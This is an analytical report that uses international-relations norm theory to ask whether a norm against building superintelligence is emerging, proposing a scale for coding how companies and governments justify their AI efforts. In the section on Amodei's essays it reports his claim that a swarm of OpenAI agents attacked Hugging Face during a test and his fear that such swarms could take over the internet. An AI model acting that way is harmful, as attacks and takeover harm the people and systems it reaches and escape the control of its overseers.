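# How to tell whether an international norm against building superintelligence is emerging

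## What a norm is and why a new one is hard to observe

An international norm is a standard of behaviour that states, and sometimes companies and other organisations, share and expect one another to meet. Nearly all governments now condemn slavery, torture and chemical weapons, for example, and a government that uses torture tends to deny it or call it something else. In recent years scientists, legislators and campaigners have called for a norm against building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system yet, but several companies say they are trying to. Some governments have started to discuss limits, and it is not obvious whether these calls and discussions amount to a norm.

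Constructivist scholars of international relations hold that shared ideas shape what states want and do, and they have studied how norms emerge since the late 1980s. They worked mostly on norms whose outcomes they already knew, such as votes for women or the ban on landmines. The outcome for superintelligence is still unknown, so an observer has to decide beforehand what would count as a norm and what would only resemble one.

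### How norms start and spread

Most of these scholars define a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity", following Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). The word "appropriate" separates a norm from a habit. People disapprove when someone breaks a norm, and either approve when someone keeps it or take no notice because they expected it. Finnemore and Sikkink borrow a formula from the political scientist James Fearon: good people do (or do not do) X in situations A, B and C. "Good" only means good in the eyes of those who hold the norm. Slaveholders, and many people who owned no slaves, thought slavery appropriate, and the institution depended on that belief.

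Finnemore and Sikkink describe the growth of a norm in three stages. In the first, emergence, norm entrepreneurs (people with strong views about proper conduct, usually working through an organisation) try to persuade governments. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, is a classic example. He helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and bring about the first Geneva Convention, under which armies treat medics and the wounded as neutral. Commanders at the time regarded captured medics as spoils of war, so Dunant also had to overturn an existing norm.

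If entrepreneurs win over a critical mass of states, the norm reaches a tipping point. A critical mass is rarely less than a third of all states, and it has to include some of the states that matter most to the issue. In the cascade that follows, governments adopt the norm quickly, even where nobody at home is asking for it, because they want to look legitimate, to belong and to think well of themselves. The last stage is internalization, when people stop arguing about the norm and follow it without thinking.

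Women's suffrage fits the pattern well. Between 1848, the year of the Seneca Falls Conference, and 1930, twenty countries adopted it, all under strong pressure from domestic suffrage organisations. Some forty-eight countries adopted it in the next twenty years, when domestic pressure was no longer necessary.

The pattern is much less useful for prediction. Temperance activists, many of whom had also worked against slavery and for suffrage, ran a powerful international campaign against alcohol, but it never reached a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that scholars had no theory of why tipping happens and could not predict when it would. An observer in 1880 could not have used the three stages to tell whether suffrage or temperance would win.

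Orchard and Wiener (2023), in *Norms and Norm Contestation*, also criticize the model for casting entrepreneurs as outsiders who lobby governments, although a state or a president can be one, and for assuming that a norm keeps a fixed meaning once states have written it down. They discuss "antipreneurs", who defend the status quo against a new norm, as Russia has done against the Responsibility to Protect, the doctrine that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities.

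Opponents of this sort are easy to find in the debate over superintelligence. In September 2026, more than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, and the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Open opposition is consistent with an emerging norm, since new norms have to compete with old ones, but it is equally consistent with a failing campaign, so on its own it is weak evidence either way.

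### Why the evidence is always indirect

Nobody can observe a norm directly, because a norm consists of what people expect of one another. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that political scientists also have to infer interests and threats. Norms can be inferred from what people say, because those who feel bound by a standard, or know that others do, explain their actions. In the 1990s the United States government gave reasons why it had to keep using landmines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that American officials would not have needed to mention the subject if a norm against landmines had not been emerging.

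An indicator is anything observable that is more likely if a norm exists than if it does not. Excuses are one indicator, and denial, secrecy and criticism of others can be too.

Conformity alone is poor evidence of a norm. To avoid circular reasoning, Finnemore and Sikkink separate the existence of a norm from the behaviour that scholars hope to explain with it. For example, a researcher might notice that states do not use some weapon, conclude that a norm forbids it, and then cite the norm to explain why states do not use it. The states may have abstained because the weapon was useless or expensive, or because they feared retaliation. Restraint is evidence of a norm only where an observer can rule out reasons like these. A norm can also exist while some states break it, as the American mines in Korea show, so violations do not prove that there is no norm.

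This problem is worse than usual for superintelligence. No state or company can build it yet, so the fact that none has done so is not evidence of a norm. They currently differ only in their attempts. A bid for superintelligence is a declared or evident attempt by a state or company to build it, and those making a bid can be proud of it, defensive about it or ashamed of it. If a norm is forming, it will probably first become visible in how people talk about bids.

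A complete lack of discussion is also ambiguous, because it can come from agreement or from indifference. People hardly discuss a fully internalized norm, since it doesn't occur to anyone to break it. The loud argument over superintelligence rules out a fully internalized norm against building it, but a weaker norm may exist or be emerging, or there may be none.

### Principles, heroic acts and laws

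Not all moral talk is evidence of a norm. In *What Isn't a Norm?*, Jurkovich (2019) argues that scholars have stretched the word to cover several different things, and she proposes a stricter test. Under this test, a norm has three parts: a sense that one ought to do something, a defined actor, and a specific action that others expect of that actor. A community must share all three, and they must be precise enough for people to identify a violator. Her shorter summary, *What Is . . . and Isn't . . . a Norm?* (2019), describes a norm as a social agreement about who should do what.

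A claim about what ought to happen is only a moral principle if it doesn't specify who should act. Everyone in a town may agree that nobody should have to live on the streets, but this may lead only to shared sadness, because no one in particular has failed to act. "Good governments ought to ensure everyone has adequate housing" would be a norm if people really held it.

A standard without the obligation goes beyond duty, and philosophers call it supererogatory. Jurkovich takes her example from the philosopher J. O. Urmson, who describes a soldier throwing himself on a live grenade to save his squad. His comrades will honour him for it, but none of them could have told him beforehand that he ought to do it.

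A law, unlike a norm, can also exist without anyone believing in it. Americans know that streaming films without paying is illegal, but people in Jurkovich's college dormitory did it anyway, and nobody thought less of them.

Two recent statements about AI show how much the test excludes. At the end of the UN's opening week in September 2026, the head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, said that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway had adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). In that short form, the declaration is a moral principle, because it doesn't specify who would be at fault if humans lost control. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that two months later the leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that they had paused training and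 evaluation of their most capable models at a "real competitive cost". If governments praise such a pause but nobody criticizes the companies that kept going, then pausing is generous, and no norm requires it.

Jurkovich argues that the reaction to a violation is both necessary and sufficient evidence of a norm, and that verbal justification is neither, because people also justify acts that nobody required of them. This conflicts with the landmine example, which relies entirely on what American officials said. Her objection works well against praise, and against an actor who explains a good deed by saying it was the right thing to do. It seems weaker against excuses. American officials were explaining why they had not done what others expected, whereas people don't make excuses for failing to jump on a grenade, because nobody expects them to. So it matters whether an actor is claiming credit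 or asking for an exception. A reaction may not be necessary evidence either, since nobody has occasion to react if nobody breaks the norm.

A taboo is the strongest kind of norm, a prohibition so deeply held that people hardly weigh the pros and cons of breaking it and think badly of anyone who raises the idea. Very few norms are taboos, and a new norm almost never is. Taboos can also weaken. Orchard and Wiener give the example of the torture taboo, where growing objections to applying the ban show that people no longer take it for granted.

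A norm is a rule, whereas stigma is the social discredit that attaches to an actor because of what it does or is. Breaking a norm brings stigma, so stigma can be evidence of a norm, but an actor can also attract it for other reasons. Many people dislike AI companies because of lost jobs, data centres or their founders' wealth. A hostile crowd outside a laboratory is therefore poor evidence of a norm against superintelligence unless the people in it object to superintelligence.

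### Two ways to grade a norm

Norms vary in strength, and *Which norms matter?* (Legro 1997) grades them by three criteria. Specificity is how clearly a rule separates what it forbids from what it allows. Durability is how long the rule has lasted and how well it has survived challenges. Concordance is how widely actors accept the rule in what they say and do.

*Conceptualizing and assessing norm strength in International Relations* (Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon, 2021) keeps concordance and adds institutionalization, meaning how far states have written the norm into laws, treaties and the mandates of organisations. The paper applies both measures to two norms about how societies should deal with past atrocities. Legal accountability, the idea that states should put perpetrators on trial, became a norm in the early 1990s and is strong today. Truth-seeking, the idea that states should establish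 what happened, emerged later and remains weak.

The choice of scheme affects how a new norm is graded. A new norm scores low on Legro's durability criterion, however quickly it is spreading. Institutionalization doesn't count against new norms in the same way, but a rule can score well on it just by being written into treaties. By January 2017, 165 states had ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which includes a right to food. Yet other governments do not shame the United Kingdom at UN meetings, even though at least four million Britons lacked secure access to food, by the count Jurkovich cites. She concludes that the right to food is a law but not a norm. A scholar who counted ratifications would conclude that it is a norm. Lesch and Zimmermann (2025), in *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, find that measures of this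 kind vary widely and have often led to competing conclusions. That is a good reason to report the grades separately rather than add them up.

Legro's criteria are easiest to understand when applied to a concrete proposal. The most detailed one for superintelligence comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects misaligned superintelligence to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that member states forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to train a model) and approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

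The rule is specific enough that an inspector could identify a violator by counting. It is less specific about what it is ultimately meant to prevent. The proposed limits on research into algorithms are vaguer than the limits on chips, and the authors admit that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which nobody considers a superintelligence, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit.

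The rule has no durability, since no state has adopted it and no challenge has tested it. It would also weaken in a way most norms don't, because algorithms keep improving. Each year companies will be able to train a more capable model just under the same limit, so governments would have to keep revising it to preserve its purpose.

Concordance is also close to nil. The plan depends on the United States and China leading a coalition, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for it does not yet exist. Aguirre notes that at the UN in September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The draft is therefore a precise rule that almost nobody in power has accepted. One would expect roughly this both from entrepreneurs at the start of the emergence stage and from a proposal that will be forgotten.

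### The candidate norm, and proposals only to slow down

Most people who speak of a ban are referring to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which appeared on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in force until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

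The call to prohibit superintelligence has a long and politically mixed list of signatories. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, counts five Nobel laureates among the first to sign, along with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. The Future of Life Institute later counted more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Support this broad makes it harder to dismiss the idea as one faction's cause. But the officials Hardin names have left office and signed for themselves, so the list does not show whether states agree. The organisers say they want to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and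 public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. That is a sensible aim for norm entrepreneurs, because a private conviction becomes part of a norm only when its holders know that others share it.

The wording has a gap under Jurkovich's test because the signatories want a prohibition but do not name who should impose it or who must obey. With those actors added, the candidate norm would be that no state or company should build superintelligence, and no state should let anyone under its authority build it, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably and strong public support for doing it. A stricter version has no "until". TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that in December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently, with prison for executives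 who broke the law. This report uses "prohibition norm" for both versions, meaning the norm that nobody should build superintelligence, either ever or until stated conditions are met.

The supporters do not quite agree on what they want to prohibit. The preamble to the Statement defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while in Hardin's announcement the threshold is only "most." Sanders's definition covers AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions and also any AI that could threaten humanity, which might include systems that are not superintelligent. By Legro's standard, then, the most popular form of the norm is much less specific than the draft treaty.

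Other proposals would only slow development or attach conditions to it. The Future of Life Institute's own open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but did not ask anyone to give up the goal of building superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* lists the letter among the forerunners of the Statement. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Anthropic later delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* recounts. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, spoke similarly of "responsible pacing".

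OpenAI's leaders went further on 30 November 2026. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which developers could raise as safety improves, and wrote that they would rather never build it than give up human control over the future. In the same text they called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, as Infobae's *Debemos garantizar que las personas sigan teniendo el control* (2026) reported.

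All of these fall under what may be called a conduct norm, under which anyone may pursue superintelligence, but only safely, under human control or at a controlled pace. Such a norm is close to a conditional prohibition. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and as a simple demand for adequate safety measures. The difference is that a conditional prohibition bars everyone from trying until scientists and the public are satisfied, while a conduct norm lets developers continue and add safeguards as they go.

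That leaves three readings of the evidence from 2024 to 2026, and they differ most in how people would react to a bid.

| Reading | What actors share | Likely reaction to a careful, open bid | Likely reaction to a reckless bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norm is emerging | Nothing beyond their own interests | Applause, indifference or commercial rivalry | Complaints from those it harms |
| A conduct norm is emerging | The view that superintelligence needs safeguards, human control or a controlled pace | Acceptance, perhaps praise | Disapproval, including from other developers |
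| A prohibition norm is emerging | The view that nobody should build it, ever or yet | Disapproval of the bid itself | Disapproval of the bid itself, and of the recklessness |

The column for the careful bid best distinguishes a conduct norm from a prohibition norm. When a government condemns a laboratory for a security failure, that is evidence against the first reading but not for the third. Most of the official talk in late 2026, including Guterres's, is of this kind.

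### Whose norm it would be

International norms usually bind states. Finnemore and Sikkink consider only standards for states, though they note an exception in environmental politics, where activists targeted companies directly, for instance by campaigning against McDonald's clamshell sandwich boxes. Superintelligence looks more like this exception, because companies are making most of the attempts to build it.

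The proposals therefore differ in whom they would bind. Scher and colleagues would bind states, which would then have to police their own industries. Sanders would bind companies through American law. OpenAI's leaders want every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment they made. ControlAI's campaign page *Superintelligent AI* says that "we" can prevent the danger by prohibiting superintelligent AI but, like the Statement, does not specify who must act.

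This matters for evidence because shaming requires someone to blame. Jurkovich cites Kenneth Roth, then head of Human Rights Watch, who held that public shaming works only where the violation, the violator and the remedy are all clear, and that diffuse responsibility reduces the stigma on any one party. A company can blame its rivals or a government that set no rules, and a government can blame the company or China. A norm could also exist in one community and not in another. AI researchers might come to regard an attempt to build superintelligence as disgraceful while finance ministers compete to host it. An observer who finds disapproval therefore has to record who disapproves, and of whom.

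Companies have been open about pursuing superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. in June 2024 with superintelligence as its only product. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was turning towards superintelligence. Meta set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs that summer. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named artificial superintelligence as a goal in September 2025, and Microsoft announced a superintelligence team in November, about two weeks after the Statement came out. A year later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" but urged the industry to question whether it was inevitable, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. Governments' aims are harder to determine, partly because the Trump administration has used "super intelligence"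 to mean AI in general since September 2026, so an American official who promises to lead the world in it may not be announcing an attempt to build superintelligence.

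## The reasons governments and companies give

When a company announces a bid for superintelligence, the reasons it gives help show whether it expects no objections, or expects some and thinks it can answer them. Few people explain why they are wearing shoes, but someone who keeps them on in a mosque will probably have an explanation. Constructivists rely on explanations like this more than on any other kind of evidence.

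A minister who defends a policy to other governments picks an argument she expects them to accept, so her choice shows what she believes about their standards, even if she does not share them. Public reasons are also plentiful. Finnemore and Sikkink note that norms leave "an extensive trail of communication", which a scholar can read in speeches and letters without guessing at anyone's private thoughts.

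### Why an excuse can support a rule

A government can accept the goal of a ban even as it explains why it won't join, as the United States did with landmines. In September 1997 governments met in Oslo to finish the Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. The United States asked them to exempt the Korean peninsula and to let members delay compliance. They refused, and President Clinton announced that he would not sign. He endorsed the goal of a ban, rather than defending mines as an ordinary weapon that was nobody else's business, but argued that American troops in Korea needed them against a much larger North Korean army. He also ordered the Pentagon to find alternatives so that the United States could give up the mines elsewhere by 2003 and have replacements ready for Korea by 2006.

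Later administrations kept giving reasons, but the reasons changed. In 2014 the Obama administration gave up anti-personnel mines everywhere except Korea. In 2020 the first Trump administration dropped that limit and argued that its newer mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, reduced the danger to civilians. The Pentagon had gone from asking for an exception to claiming that its weapon did not cause the harm that the ban was meant to prevent.

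By the time Finnemore and Sikkink wrote about this case, 122 countries had signed the treaty, so the American excuse only confirmed a norm for which there was plenty of other evidence. No comparable treaty exists against superintelligence, so evidence of a norm has to come more from excuses, and those excuses deserve more suspicion.

The theoretical case for reading excuses in this way comes from Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie (1986), in *International Organization: A State of the Art on an Art of the State*. Most scholars at the time judged international rules by whether states obeyed them. Kratochwil and Ruggie objected that this treats a norm like a law of physics. A stone that fell upwards would refute the law of gravity, but a drunk driver does not refute the law against drunk driving. Even if half the population drove drunk, that alone would not refute it, because the community's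 judgment of the drivers would also matter. They wanted scholars to study justifications, pleas for understanding and admissions of guilt, and how other states responded to them.

Taken too far, this argument makes it hard to see what could count against a norm, because breaking a rule does not refute it and excusing the breach confirms it. Kratochwil and Ruggie's emphasis on the response to a breach suggests that a norm is weakening when people break it without excuses and others stop asking for any.

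The International Court of Justice reached a similar view in the same year. Nicaragua had sued the United States for arming the contra rebels and laying mines in its ports. The judges had to decide whether customary law forbade force and intervention. Such law binds states without a treaty because they generally follow it and believe that they must. States often use force, but the Court said in paragraph 186 that it did not expect perfect obedience. States only had to act generally in line with the rule and generally treat departures as breaches, not as signs of a new rule. If a state defends its conduct by appealing to exceptions or justifications "contained within the rule itself", its attitude confirms the rule, whether or not the defence is valid. The United States had claimed to be defending El Salvador. The Court rejected that claim, but by the Court's own reasoning the claim still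 supported the rule against force.

Paragraph 186 covers only excuses allowed by a rule that states already recognise and mostly follow, which is narrower than people sometimes suggest. A burglar who pleads self-defence is using an excuse that the law on violence allows, but one who says that property is theft is rejecting the law on burglary. Some lawyers thought that even this gave too much weight to what states said. Anthony D'Amato, in *Trashing Customary International Law* (1987), complained that the Court had started from the rule and paid too little attention to what states did.

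### From excuses to a coding scale

Governments under pressure to follow a rule often respond without fully accepting or rejecting it. Dixon (2017), in *Rhetorical Adaptation and Resistance to International Norms*, uses the term "rhetorical adaptation" for cases where a government draws on the content of a norm to resist pressure to comply or to make a violation look smaller. She distinguishes four types and traces a sequence of these adaptations over six decades in how Turkey has described the Armenian genocide since the Second World War.

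In norm disregard, a government speaks as though the norm were irrelevant. In norm avoidance, it describes its conduct so that the norm doesn't seem to apply, as when Turkish officials spoke of wartime relocation. In norm interpretation, it argues about what the norm means, for example by insisting that genocide requires an intent to destroy a group and that the Ottoman government had no such intent. In norm signaling, it shows support for the norm while still resisting its application. Turkey's 2005 proposal for a joint commission of historians is arguably an example.

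People can also agree on a norm and disagree about what it requires. In *Beyond Internalization*, Anette Stimmer (2019) separates the justification people appeal to (the frame) from the action they demand (the claim). If the two sides of a dispute agree only on the frame, the result is "norm recognition", in which both accept that the norm applies but keep arguing about what to do. If they agree only on the claim, the result is "norm neglect". Agreement on both clarifies the norm, and agreement on neither leaves an impasse.

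Much of the argument about superintelligence is over what should be done. The Future of Life Institute and OpenAI's leaders both justify their positions by appealing to human control, so a researcher who recorded only their justifications would miss most of their disagreement.

Dixon's and Stimmer's distinctions suggest a four-step scale for coding what people say about attempts to build superintelligence. The lowest step is conceding nothing in public to the norm against building it, and the highest is treating a breach of that norm as indefensible.

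| Code | What the speaker does | Example from an older norm |
|---|---|---|
| Offers no reason | Announces the conduct without answering the standard | Commanders before 1864 who took enemy medics as spoils of war |
| Claims an exception | Accepts the standard or the concern behind it, but says this case is different | Clinton on mines in Korea, 1997 |
| Claims to meet the standard | Says that the conduct is what the standard allows or asks for | The Pentagon on self-destructing mines, 2020 |
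| Denies the conduct | Says that it is not doing the thing at all | Syria on chemical weapons, from 2013 |

Norm disregard falls under the first code. Norm avoidance usually counts as an exception and norm interpretation as a claim to meet the standard, although the two can be hard to tell apart. Norm signaling can accompany any of them. A denial needs checking against other evidence, because some denials are true.

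Coders would apply the scale to each statement twice, once for the conduct norm and once for the prohibition norm, because the same sentence can answer the first and ignore the second. Praise for the benefits of superintelligence would count as a reason only when the speaker offers it in reply to an objection, since companies routinely praise their products. Coders would record an attack on the standard itself as "offers no reason", with a note, because the speaker is refusing to be held to it. They would not code statements about other people's conduct. They would mark separately whether the speaker argues that a worse actor would build superintelligence first, which is a common way of claiming an exception.

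The scale is only useful if two people who apply it separately get similar results. Suppose that two coders read the same 20 statements and give the same code to 16 of them. They agree on 80 per cent, but they would have agreed on some by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that they could have achieved beyond chance. If chance alone would produce agreement on 50 per cent, then

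κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6.

This is the top of the "moderate" range by a common rule of thumb. Chance agreement depends on how often the coders use each code. Two coders who use two codes equally often would agree on half the statements by chance. With four codes in equal use, chance agreement falls to 25 per cent, and the same 16 matches would give a kappa of about 0.73. But with two codes, if both coders put nine statements in ten under the same one, chance agreement rises to 82 per cent, and 16 matches would give a kappa slightly below zero. This could easily happen with statements from AI companies, because nearly all of the companies claim to be careful.

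Twenty statements are also too few. The standard error of kappa in this example is about 0.18, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.95. A serious study would need a few hundred statements. It would also need to choose them by a fixed rule, such as including every mention of superintelligence by the heads of the ten largest AI companies, because famous statements are not typical.

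### What the builders have said

The table applies the scale to eight well-known statements. No second coder has checked the codes, and at least one is open to dispute.

| Date | Speaker | Prohibition norm | Conduct norm | "A worse actor would build it first" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Offers no reason | Claims to meet it | No |
| July 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Offers no reason | Claims to meet it | No |
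| September 2026 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Claims an exception | Claims to meet it | Yes |
| September 2026 | JD Vance, US vice president | No code: judges others | No code: judges others | No |
| 22 September 2026 | Donald Trump, US president | Offers no reason (rejects it) | Claims to meet it, barely | No |
| 22 September 2026 | António Guterres, UN | No code: judges others | No code: judges others | No |
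| November 2026 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Claims an exception | Claims to meet it | Yes |
| 22 November 2026 | Alexandr Wang, Meta | Offers no reason | Claims to meet it | No |

Altman and Zuckerberg did not sound defensive when they declared that their companies were pursuing superintelligence. In *Reflections* (January 2025), Altman wrote that OpenAI was starting to aim for superintelligence "in the true sense of the word" and that its staff were "here for the glorious future". In *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), Zuckerberg wrote that developing it was "now in sight" and that Meta wanted to bring it to everyone, whereas he said rivals wanted to direct it centrally and automate all valuable work. That comes close to saying that worse actors are in the race, but he did not give it as his reason for building superintelligence. On safety, Altman wrote of the need for great care,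 and Zuckerberg promised to be rigorous about new risks.

Neither answered the suggestion that he should not try to build superintelligence at all. Their silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because people rarely answer an objection that few have raised, and the best-known call for a prohibition, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, only appeared that October.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", while building it too fast would be reckless. He describes Anthropic's course as a middle way but admits that it is no longer enough. He argues that AI has started to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that summer. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar but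 more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

He proposes a narrow remedy. By "pacing" he means giving companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, not halting training or technical progress. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. His argument counts as claiming an exception to the prohibition norm, because he accepts that the danger is real and explains why Anthropic should build anyway.

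*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) puts the exception more bluntly, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He adds in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe they could not. This seems close to the conditional prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, but it puts the burden of proof on the other side, because Amodei wants to continue until Anthropic becomes convinced that nobody can build AI safely.

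Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top" because other companies copy its safety practices, and he denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In the same essay he concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as an admission that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence, and argues that its example makes others race too. Amodei writes of "AI" in these passages, not superintelligence, so a strict coder might say that he has not admitted to a bid for superintelligence. Either way, he seems to regard "racing" as a charge he has to rebut, though he is willing to say that he is building powerful AI.

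Wang's essay is the hardest to code. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he called it "lazy" to think that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task left is to make it safe. He wanted the whole industry to leave its "default path". The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he did not say whether Meta was on that path.

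The next day Wang defended Meta in a post that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and that Zuckerberg wanted laboratories to use most of their computing power to serve people, not to run AI that improves itself. These are claims to meet the conduct norm. They do not explain why Meta should build superintelligence at all, so the code for the prohibition norm is "offers no reason". Another coder could reasonably read the remark about computing power as a partial denial that Meta is trying to build superintelligence by the most dangerous route, which would put it at the other end of the scale.

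### What governments have said

On the All-In podcast in September 2026, Vance complained that people at the frontier of AI were building a monster and then calling for world government to deal with it. NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation* quotes him as saying, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." This sounds like the prohibition norm in its plainest form. He added that if it was too late to stop, the companies should build defences and share them with firms that wanted protection from hacking.

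Vance probably did not mean that nobody should build superintelligence. Two weeks later he dismissed fears that AI would become a "Skynet" that seizes nuclear weapons, though he granted that frontier models already posed serious cybersecurity risks (IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026)). His earlier remark challenged the laboratories by implying that they either did not believe their own warnings or should stop work. That argument persuades only people who already think that someone who believes he is building a monster ought to stop. This moral premise is much weaker than a norm against superintelligence, because people can accept it and still deny that anyone is building a monster.

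Trump openly rejected the standard. In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, he refused any "globalist scheme of control" for AI, which he had just renamed "super intelligence" (SI), and said that whoever wins SI wins. He added, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (extract in RedState's *Trump*, 2026). In Dixon's terms this is rejection rather than adaptation, because he borrowed nothing from the norm to resist it.

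Even so, Trump kept promising to be careful. In a post that September he called warnings of AI doom a bigger hoax than climate change, but also said that the Justice Department would rein things in if necessary (Vesti.bg's *Тръмп*). He made the same promise at the UN. In October he told a rally that the technology could become "too super" and needed watching (1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI*). By 6 November he was "100% in favor" of it, and the only reason he gave was the wealth it would bring to states that welcomed it (Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*). When he talked about winning, he said that the winner wins and that America was ahead. He did not say that Chinese AI would be more dangerous, so his reasoning differs from Amodei's argument about authoritarian powers.

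Other leaders at the UN that week wanted more control over AI. Guterres told the Assembly that people were "handing power to machines" and warned of artificial agents going rogue (Kelemen, *Trump lays out his agenda as middle powers call for more cooperation*, 2026). He also counts runaway AI as an existential threat, alongside the climate crisis and growing inequality (Qazinform, *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address*, 2026). France's Emmanuel Macron and Finland's Alexander Stubb pressed for stronger controls, according to Aguirre. The next day Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

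These speeches get no code because the speakers were not defending their own attempts to build superintelligence. They are still evidence of what the audience expects. In these accounts, the leaders demanded safeguards and cooperation. People who held the prohibition norm would probably have asked a company or government why it was trying to build superintelligence at all, but none of the leaders did.

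China's position is harder to classify. The government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control at all times, which is a conduct norm. The sharpest Chinese reply to Amodei came from the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper that does not formally represent the government. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes a passage from it accusing Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei's argument is largely about China, so this rejection is unsurprising. Kratochwil and Ruggie would count it as evidence too. Amodei's excuse persuaded his competitors, but not the White House or the *Global Times*. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

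### Explanations that need no norm

Companies may talk about danger and caution for reasons unrelated to a norm, such as attracting investors, protecting themselves in court, shaping the rules or heading off stricter ones. Each motive would lead them to say slightly different things at slightly different times.

Marketing explains the declarations of 2025 fairly well. Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, compares the heralds of superintelligence to those of fusion energy, who always need one more round of investment, and complains that nobody knows how to measure a superintelligence. That would make it a convenient goal to promise. Anthropic also had money at stake in September 2026. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that the company had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus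 for a public offering, and Alberto lists "a marketing ploy" before the offering among the ways people read Amodei's essay. Yet Amodei was telling prospective investors that his main product should improve more slowly. A reputation for caution may also attract buyers, but only if they care about caution.

A company that fears lawsuits would list its precautions and admit nothing. Wang's post of 23 November fits this, citing "rigorous processes to make sure every step we take is safe and positive". Amodei's first essay does not, because he wrote in it that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack but less severe had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and a plaintiff's lawyer could quote that.

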